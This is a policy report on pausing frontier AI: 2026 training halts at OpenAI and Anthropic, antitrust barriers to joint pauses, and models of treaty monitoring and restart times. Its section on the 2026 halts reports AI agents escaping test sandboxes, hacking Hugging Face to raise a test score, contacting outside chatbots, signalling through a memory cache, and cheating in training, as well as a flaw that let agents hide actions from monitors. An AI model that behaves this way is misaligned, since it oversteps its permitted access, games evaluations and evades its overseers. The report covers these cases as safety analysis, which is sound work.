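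Storing two-thirds of the world's AI chips would disrupt businesses and users everywhere. The restrictions on Iran were less disruptive because, although low-enriched uranium also fuels civilian power reactors, few people's daily work depended on Iran's centrifuges. If the chips stay in service, they are already installed and powered, so their owner could restart training in less than Salehi's 45 days. The nearest equivalent to removing Iran's pipework is Plan A's proposal to remove the fast network between racks.

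The 25-kilogram figure is the hardest part of the Iran precedent to apply to AI. It is a convention, since advanced designs may need only about 15 kilograms and a country would probably want more than one bomb. But both sides could calculate how long Iran would take to produce that amount. There is no agreed measure of the training, data or algorithms needed for AI that improves itself, and experts could disagree by years about how long a developer would take to build it under the same set of limits.

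Measurement helped settle some of the assumptions about Iran. The United States reportedly uses its own set of IR-1 centrifuges to check how well they perform. A regulator could similarly time the restart of an idle AI cluster, but it could not safely time a full breakout, because finishing the test would mean building the dangerous system.

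## The training pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their frontier training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI paused again in September. Both acted voluntarily and decided for themselves when to resume. They kept their chips, models and staff, so these are real examples of a frontier developer pausing with everything it needs to restart. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and neither company stopped all its work.

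### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They did it to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from 18 August, describes the company's response to the breach. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it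 made its training environments more secure and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI raised a second concern on 7 August, when it told reporters it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, many of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

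OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said that month, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast.

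OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The August post calls the large run "planned", while the September one calls it "previously paused", so it is unclear whether OpenAI began a new run or continued an interrupted one. Continuing from a checkpoint would be quicker than starting a new run.

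### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which its unreleased models practise. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that automatically detects when a model tries to escape its environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

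Outsiders would have struggled to notice this pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about the time it disclosed the pause. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that this model had finished training well before then. A developer can therefore keep releasing models for weeks after it stops training.

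### OpenAI's September halt

In September, OpenAI was training an AI agent in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agent reached the web and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. Stopping internal use made this pause broader, because researchers use existing models to help build new ones.

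OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. It had left a few connections open for uses such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service involved. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also escaped from virtual machines and exchanged messages by manipulating a processor's memory cache. These tests used a vast amount of computing power, so many of OpenAI's chips were probably busy while training was paused.

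OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI intends to keep the models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not explained what safeguards would be sufficient.

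OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the 22-day pause, 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could have performed $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, three-quarters of California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
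| OpenAI, largest run | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A working classifier, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Tests by AI agents, repairs and no internet access |

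### What prompted the halts

No compute threshold prompted any of these halts. Most followed something a model had done, and the restrictions on Astra followed an assessment of what it might be able to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

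A training compute threshold would have been a poor substitute. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and training thresholds do not count the compute used to run models. Compute is also at best a guide to capability, and a more capable model can behave better than a weaker one. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so elsewhere.

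Anthropic has some evidence to support its focus on training environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents in July. Anthropic thinks other causes contributed too.

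Public pressure may also have played a part. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that led the AI Futures Project to draft its rules for American companies. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents also prompted the letter, so the letter and the pauses may have had the same cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training.

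### How quickly training could have restarted

The companies chose when to resume, so the length of each halt does not measure how quickly they could technically have restarted. Most of the known delays came from safety work. OpenAI had to build stronger isolation and move workloads to it, while Anthropic had to build a classifier and review environments by hand. A developer secretly breaking an agreement could skip this work.

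The September halt gives a rough upper limit on how long a technical restart takes. Its 11 days included tests and repairs as well as any time OpenAI needed to restart its training runs. If frontier-scale runs were under way on 1 October, the technical restart took at most 11 days and possibly much less. However, OpenAI may have brought its runs back gradually, as it did in the summer. The limit also applies only to a very short halt, after which the staff were still in place and the software was up to date. Restarting a cluster after a year could take much longer.

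Anthropic's post contains other evidence from earlier in the year:

- In February, the company noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier checkpoint. A developer that has kept its checkpoints can therefore return to one without repeating the whole run. The post does not give the time needed to change the environments.
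- In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and brought those back only after fixing them. Checking the training tasks could thus slow a restart even if the chips were ready.
- That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pre-training or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. A developer can therefore move staff to other work for two or three months without losing them.

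New safeguards can also slow training after it resumes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A 30-day job that consisted entirely of running monitored models would then take 36 days on the same chips. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the model, so the delay would usually be smaller.

### What a promise to pause is worth

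Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. The policy once committed the company to pausing the development and deployment of models if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* how Anthropic's pause commitment weakened. The first version of the policy let Anthropic relax its protections in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The third version, on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

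Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a new level could trigger costly protections or a pause. It now promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months. It will adopt some stronger protections only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

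Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that poses unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

Six months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training anyway. This shows that a company may accept a short, partial halt without a written commitment, but it is weak evidence about the pause described in the old policy, which would have covered both development and deployment and could have lasted as long as the protections took to build. The summer halts set the companies back much less. OpenAI's lasted two weeks, about a tenth of even the AI Futures Project's lower estimate of America's lead over China.

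OpenAI's framework is also a voluntary policy that the company can change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework on the same day it announced its two-week pause. The new version may well be stricter. On 28 September, during the company's second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In a full safety case, a developer would set out the evidence that a run was acceptably safe, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this standard as an aspiration.

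California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which could give a written promise some legal force. But Anthropic has published a separate document to meet its legal duties, and companies have a reason to promise less if they might be held to their promises.

Outside checks were also limited. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses a good first step but wanted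 "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Coordinated pausing

Companies could instead agree in advance when to stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal from 2023, describe a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models, and stops publishing related research.
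3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The fifth step ties resumption to safety rather than to a fixed end date, but the proposal does not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or which models count as similar. It includes several ways to check compliance, such as protecting whistleblowers or giving an auditor the power to investigate.

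Under this scheme, a paused developer would also stay well prepared to restart. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers should plan how to use the idle computing power for other projects. This would make a pause cheaper but also keep the chips in working order. The fourth step may involve fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make the model safer, so parts of the training system would remain in use. An inspector would have to distinguish this safety training from the training that had to stop.

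OpenAI's response in August resembled most of these steps. It tested Astra, paused work that did not meet its requirements, added safeguards and then resumed. No agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause, but its public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to investigate and find incidents of its own. A public warning can lead a rival to act without a formal scheme, but it cannot be relied on to do so.

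### The antitrust obstacle

Companies have a commercial reason to want an agreement to pause, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

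Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

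The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead compares them:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have made no agreement |
| Companies agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could treat this as an illegal limit on output |
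| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| The law requires companies to pause | Largely removed, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is the safest legally, but no company can count on the others to stop. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

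A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. But the risk of years of litigation and triple damages could still stop companies from making an agreement that a court might eventually have allowed.

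The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models crossed defined capability thresholds. The government-imposed pauses that the AI Futures Project proposed would have the same legal advantage. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already consulting on guidance about cooperation between competitors, could explain when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits. This would reduce the uncertainty, but state attorneys general could still sue.

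## A model of how waiting shortens the time to react

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted days or weeks, so neither company's stock of chips had time to grow much. A pause under an international agreement could last for years while new chips kept arriving. A country that broke the agreement in its third year would have far more computing power than it had at the start, so it would need less time to overtake a rival that was still waiting. Gan uses an economic model to estimate how much a longer pause shortens that time.

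### How fast a secret restart catches up

The model begins when the leading country has AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research. It ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the first point to 1 at the second, and rises at the speed

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The speed of progress is research productivity, $\phi(F)$, multiplied by research capacity, $(xK)^\varepsilon$. $K$ is the country's total computing power and $x$ is the share it spends on improving its models, so $xK$ is its research computing. The exponent $\varepsilon$ sets how much extra computing helps. Gan assumes it is one half, so research capacity is the square root of research computing, and four times the computing doubles the speed. Research productivity rises tenfold between the two points because better models help more with research.

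Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so in a year it quadruples and research capacity doubles. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, reaching the halfway point after about 15.

A second country is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

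The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed set by $a_B$ and grows with research capacity at the rate $\gamma$. The second term is copying, which each month closes a fixed share $\delta$ (about 10.6 per cent) of the remaining gap.

Suppose both countries halt at month 0. Neither $F$ nor $F_B$ changes, so the leader's apparent lead stays the same, but $e^{\gamma t}$ keeps growing because the number of chips keeps growing. The table shows what happens if the follower secretly resumes at full speed, for different restart dates. The two middle columns, calculated from Gan's parameters, give the speeds at which the follower starts to close the gap.

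| Secret restart | Own research, share of gap per month | Copying, share of gap per month | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2.4% | 10.6% | 12 months |
| Month 12 | 4.8% | 10.6% | 8.61 months |
| Month 24 | 9.7% | 10.6% | 5.74 months |

The follower's own research becomes four times as fast in two years, but its catch-up time only halves, because extra chips do not speed up copying. Copying slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which the extra chips do speed up.

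A fixed deadline for detecting breaches would therefore stop working. Suppose a treaty required inspectors to discover any breach within a year, much as negotiators wanted a one-year margin for Iran. If the follower restarted at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have been ahead of the leader for more than a month.

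Gan inferred the importance of copying from two of the AI Futures Project's judgements, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. For both to be true, copying would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version of the calculation, a four-month lead would imply 94 per cent and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

### Two equal rivals

If the two countries have the same capability, whichever restarts first is ahead at once. The useful question is then how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the period, $\Delta$. If a country restarts $d$ months into the pause, and research capacity doubles every year, the time it needs is

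$$\tau = 12 \log_2\!\left[1 + \frac{2^{\Delta/12} - 1}{2^{d/12}}\right]$$

Let research capacity be 1 at the start of the pause. When capacity grows exponentially, the research a country does in any period is proportional to the rise in its capacity over that period. A 12-month lead equals the research done while capacity rises from 1 to 2.

After a year of waiting, capacity starts at 2 and has to reach 3, which takes $12 \log_2 1.5$, or 7.02 months. After two years it has to rise from 4 to 5, which takes $12 \log_2 1.25$, or 3.86 months. After three years the time falls to about two months.

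Equal rivals have less time to react than the leader in the first example because a country that restarts relies entirely on its own research, which benefits fully from the extra chips. Equal computing power shortens the time even if one country is still ahead. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

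### How much monitoring is enough

A shorter window makes cheating more tempting because inspectors have less time to discover it. To find out when an agreement would fail, Gan gives each outcome a score that combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the cost of developing it.

| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
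| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival cheats | 0.6 |

For example, Gan assigns survival a value of 1 and full control of AI a value of 4. If both countries pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of survival, expects half the control, and loses 0.2 because of the delay. Each country's score is $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2$, or 2.5.

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the honest country restarts and both end up racing. The threat to restart is credible because racing scores 1.0 for the honest country and waiting scores only 0.6. A potential cheat must therefore weigh 3.2 against 1.0. If its chance of being caught in time is $p$, cheating is no better than complying when

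$$3.2\,(1 - p) + 1.0\,p \le 2.5$$

This requires $p$ to be at least 32 per cent. Gan defines the intensity of monitoring, $m$, as the average number of discoveries per month while a breach is under way. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$, so deterrence requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$, a minimum that doubles if the window is halved.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for it. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring costs each of them $27m$, so neither will accept an intensity above $1.5/27$. The agreement can work only if

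$$\frac{0.383}{w} \le m \le \frac{1.5}{27}$$

The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
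| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would exceed what either country gained from the pause. Before then, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because each country would still race if it expected the other to.

A 32 per cent chance of being caught is low for an agreement about catastrophic risk. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent on the first day of the pause would take monitoring about 3.5 times as intense as the most either country would pay for.

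If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, by which time the follower could no longer catch up before the pause ended. The agreement could not work even on the first day if monitoring cost twice as much.

Baker (2023) also treats the cost of inspection as one of the main concerns in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties has been, but only with substantial preparation. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly when the political will arose. Gan's results support both recommendations, since a system that is adequate in the first year would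 need to become much stronger by the second.

The countries could also make the pause more valuable. Gan estimates that the risk during a 36-month pause would fall by about a third if the agreement committed the follower to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verified it. If the 10 per cent risk in the scores is reduced by that much, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

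### Why a quick restart helps the honest country

These results assume that the honest side can restart without delay. If there is a delay, the follower's catch-up time has to be longer by the same amount.

| Honest country's restart delay | Catch-up time needed | Last month of cooperation | Last month if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 month | 7.89 months | 14.8 | 30.6 |
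| 2 months | 8.89 months | 10.9 | 25.4 |

At the original monitoring cost, each month of delay in restarting training shortens the agreement by about four months. Keeping an unused ability to restart therefore helps an honest country deter a breach, though it also helps a rival commit one.

A rule that slowed every restart by two months would not solve this, because it would delay both the cheat's training and the honest country's response, and the delays would almost cancel out. The rule would help if the preparations for a restart were easy to notice, as they would be if engineers had to reinstall a data centre's network. It could do harm if it applied only to declared data centres and the cheat used a hidden one, because it would then delay only the response.

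### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan presents month 18.9 as an illustration and says that the values chosen for survival and control are not based on evidence. The next table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | When cooperation can work |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | Until month 10.8 |
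| Leader expects 60 per cent | Until month 2.9 |
| Leader's own secret restart also gets faster as chips multiply | Until month 12.4 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | Until month 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | Until month 19.1 |
| Risks of racing and pausing come from the model's own simulation | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

The last row is the most troubling. For the scores, Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent in a pause. But in Gan's simulation of the scenario, the chance is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a full 36-month pause. With those figures, an honest leader that discovered cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause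 would later make a race less deadly and the threat credible, but only about four months would then remain before monitoring became too expensive.

If the danger were much smaller, the countries would have less reason to pause. When Gan lowers the chance that full-speed development causes a catastrophe from 75 to 25 per cent and keeps the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible for only the first few days.

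The follower in the main example also has very little computing power. Its own research is about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability, which implies 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. China had an estimated ninth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if the United States had all the rest, China would have an eighth as much, and by the square-root rule, its research would run at about 35 per cent of American speed. Gan tries followers at 27 and 42 per cent, with less copying to compensate, and cooperation ends at months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. If the rest of the model were right, cooperation in a pause between the United States and China would probably end between those two times.

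In other ways the model may exaggerate the danger. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the main example, the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6, even if it did not react to a breach and restarted only when the 36-month pause ended. Once the follower was ahead, it would have nobody to copy, and its own research would be slow. Being overtaken would be a strategic defeat only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

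The model also assumes that the cheat secretly uses as much computing as it would in an open race, which would be very difficult to hide. Under Gan's equation, a follower that could hide only a hundredth of its research computing would need about 25 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, and about 17 months if it started at month 24. Even these times assume that a small hidden team could copy the leader as quickly as a national industry could.

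The date of month 18.9 therefore deserves little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust, because it holds in every variant that starts with a window. It follows from one assumption, that research capacity keeps growing while capability stands still. Gan takes this growth as given, but a pause might weaken the incentive to buy chips, and a treaty could limit chips directly.

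### What a cap on chips would change

Gan's equations also cover a cap on chip stocks, though Gan does not work out that case. The table shows the results for the main example and for equal rivals for whom a 12-month lead is decisive. These results assume that the cap also limits the developer that cheats, even after it restarts training.

| Growth during the pause | Follower's catch-up time at the start | After two years | Equal rivals' window at the start | After two years |
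|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double every six months | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Chips double every year | 13.3 months | 9.4 months | 14.0 months | 7.7 months |
| No new chips, but algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 12.5 months | 7.1 months | 12.7 months | 5.1 months |
| No new chips and no better algorithms | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 17.3 months | 17.3 months |

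A complete freeze would stop the window from shrinking, and slower growth would also help. For equal rivals, halving the growth rate of chips would delay the end of cooperation from month 12.4 to about month 28. Some limit on growth looks essential for a pause as long as Plan A's five years, because at Gan's growth rate the window between equal rivals would fall to about two weeks.

In the third row, which caps chips alone, the window shrinks almost as quickly as before. This assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the rate MIRI cites, and that a threefold gain in efficiency has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. The result supports MIRI's proposal to restrict research as well as hardware, although the research restrictions would be much harder to enforce than a cap on chips.

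Gan finds that halving the follower's rate of copying at the start of the pause would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, a longer delay than halving the growth of its chips would cause. By the same equation, after two years catch-up would take about 6.5 months with half the copying and 9.4 with half the chip growth. Restricting copying through security at the leading laboratories is therefore most valuable early in a pause, while limits on chips become more valuable the longer it lasts.

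If both countries had the same cap, the follower could build up to the leader's level and become the rival that can catch up in 4.4 months at the start of a pause. Negotiators might still think an equal cap is fair. Freezing both countries at their existing levels would keep the window longer, but it would also lock in the follower's disadvantage, and the follower might refuse to sign.

A cap would also have to cover hidden chips. If a country publicly stayed at its limit but secretly kept buying chips, the response window would keep shrinking without its rival knowing. The chip registers that Rahman and MIRI recommend would therefore help preserve the response window as well as enforce limits on training.

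### Does a paused laboratory catch up with the trend?

The growth of chips also affects how much progress a pause prevents. People who worry about a compute overhang expect a laboratory to make up most of the lost time after a pause. Others expect it to resume progress at its old rate, so that a one-year pause leaves it permanently a year behind.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an older essay on this dispute, concludes that the truth is somewhere in the middle but does not estimate where. It argues that a limit on training compute leads to a later rush only if laboratories can make up the lost ground and the limit either ends suddenly or is easy to evade. A limit that stays in force and works produces no rush, however much capacity has built up.

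The single-developer model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, gives one estimate of the middle. It uses the same progress equation and the same growth of chips. At full speed, the laboratory finishes in 18 months, during which its research capacity rises from 1 to about 2.83. Suppose it stops for a year at the beginning. It then resumes with a capacity of 2 and needs the same rise of 1.83, which takes it to 3.83. This takes

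$$12 \log_2\!\left(\frac{3.83}{2}\right) \approx 11.2\ \text{months}$$

The laboratory finishes 23.2 months after the original start, 5.2 months late, so it has made up more than half of the year it lost. A pause that began at month 12 would delay the finish by about 9.3 months, because less research would be left to do on the larger stock of chips.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect less catching up than this. Laboratories learn from each large run, so a $10^{28}$ FLOP run would go better if the developer had completed a $10^{27}$ run a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, which speed up later progress. A laboratory that had stopped would miss these benefits. Gan's model leaves most of them out, and its chips keep doubling whether or not the laboratory earns anything, so 5.2 months may be too short.

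But a pause may not stop all of this learning. A developer that kept its customers would still have revenue and data, and its staff could keep improving their methods with small experiments. It might make up more of the lost time than a developer that had stopped both serving customers and doing research. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close parallel, and the halts of 2026 were too short to settle the question.

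Regulators could also control how much time a laboratory makes up. In Gan's model, a laboratory that restarts a year late has four times as many chips. It could follow its original schedule, exactly a year behind, by using an eighth of its computing for capability research instead of half. A rule that held it to that share would prevent the rush and leave the rest for customers or safety research, though someone would have to check how the laboratory divided its computing. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, and AI Impacts suggests raising such a limit gradually instead of lifting it all at once.

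Freezing the laboratory's chips during the pause would have a similar effect. The laboratory would resume with a research capacity of 1, take the full 18 months, and finish a year late. Most of the disagreement about overhang is therefore about what a laboratory may accumulate while it waits.

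## How to estimate a dormant developer's restart time

In Gan's model, a developer that cheats resumes training at full speed on the day it decides to. A regulator dealing with a real company would have to estimate the delay. The method below combines studies of training systems, verification and arms control, and nobody has tested it on a real developer.

It separates restart time, which ends when a frontier-scale run is under way, from the length of the run itself:

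$$T = P + \frac{(1 - s)\,C}{N \cdot r}$$

$T$ is the total time needed to produce a newly trained model, and $P$ is the restart time. $C$ is the compute for the whole run, $s$ is the share already completed and saved, $N$ is the number of usable chips, and $r$ is the speed each chip sustains.

A hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100s, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, would have a total of $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. A $10^{26}$ FLOP run would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

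### Counting usable chips

An assessor would start with every chip the developer owns or could quickly rent, then subtract broken chips and any without a power supply. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and networking. If a developer with that many chips had given up half that supply, it could run only about half of them.

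With a tenth of its chips, the developer would need 289 days for the same run. If its chip count instead doubled every six months during a one-year pause, it would have 400,000 chips and need about 7 days.

Chips that serve customers may be poorly connected for training. *ROSE* (2026), a paper on lending serving chips to reinforcement learning, describes companies whose serving clusters may be in separate data centres, connected by links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Ordinary training exchanges an update at every step. At one byte per parameter, sending one update for a trillion-parameter model would take 40 seconds over the fastest of these links and 13 minutes over the slowest.

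The same chips are well suited to the part of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts tasks, because this is much like answering customers' queries. The assessor therefore needs separate counts of the chips that can train a new model and the chips that can help improve an existing one. A developer in a hurry might well improve an existing model, because it could use more of its chips that way.

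### Work already saved

If the developer had stopped a run at 80 per cent and kept the checkpoint, it would need only $2 \times 10^{25}$ more FLOP, which would take about 6 days.

*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) proves that a pause in training doesn't set the run back if the developer saves its complete state. The state includes the weights, a running average of recent adjustments, and the run's position in its training schedule. The length of the pause doesn't matter, because nothing in the saved state changes while training is stopped. The proof applies when the training goal and data stay the same. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer kept the full state or only the weights.

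A checkpoint loses value as training methods improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about 18 months a developer could train an equally good model from scratch with less compute than it would need to finish the old run. This assumes the developer could not apply the new methods to the old checkpoint.

### Getting a run started

Restart time depends on how long it takes to free chips from customers, test the network, prepare data and bring back staff. These jobs can mostly happen at once, and if they do, $P$ is the time the slowest one takes.

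Some of the software work is quick. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that can stop a model partway through answering requests, move it out of the chips' memory and later resume from the same point. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 55 days of pre-training on a 504-chip cluster, found that loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average.

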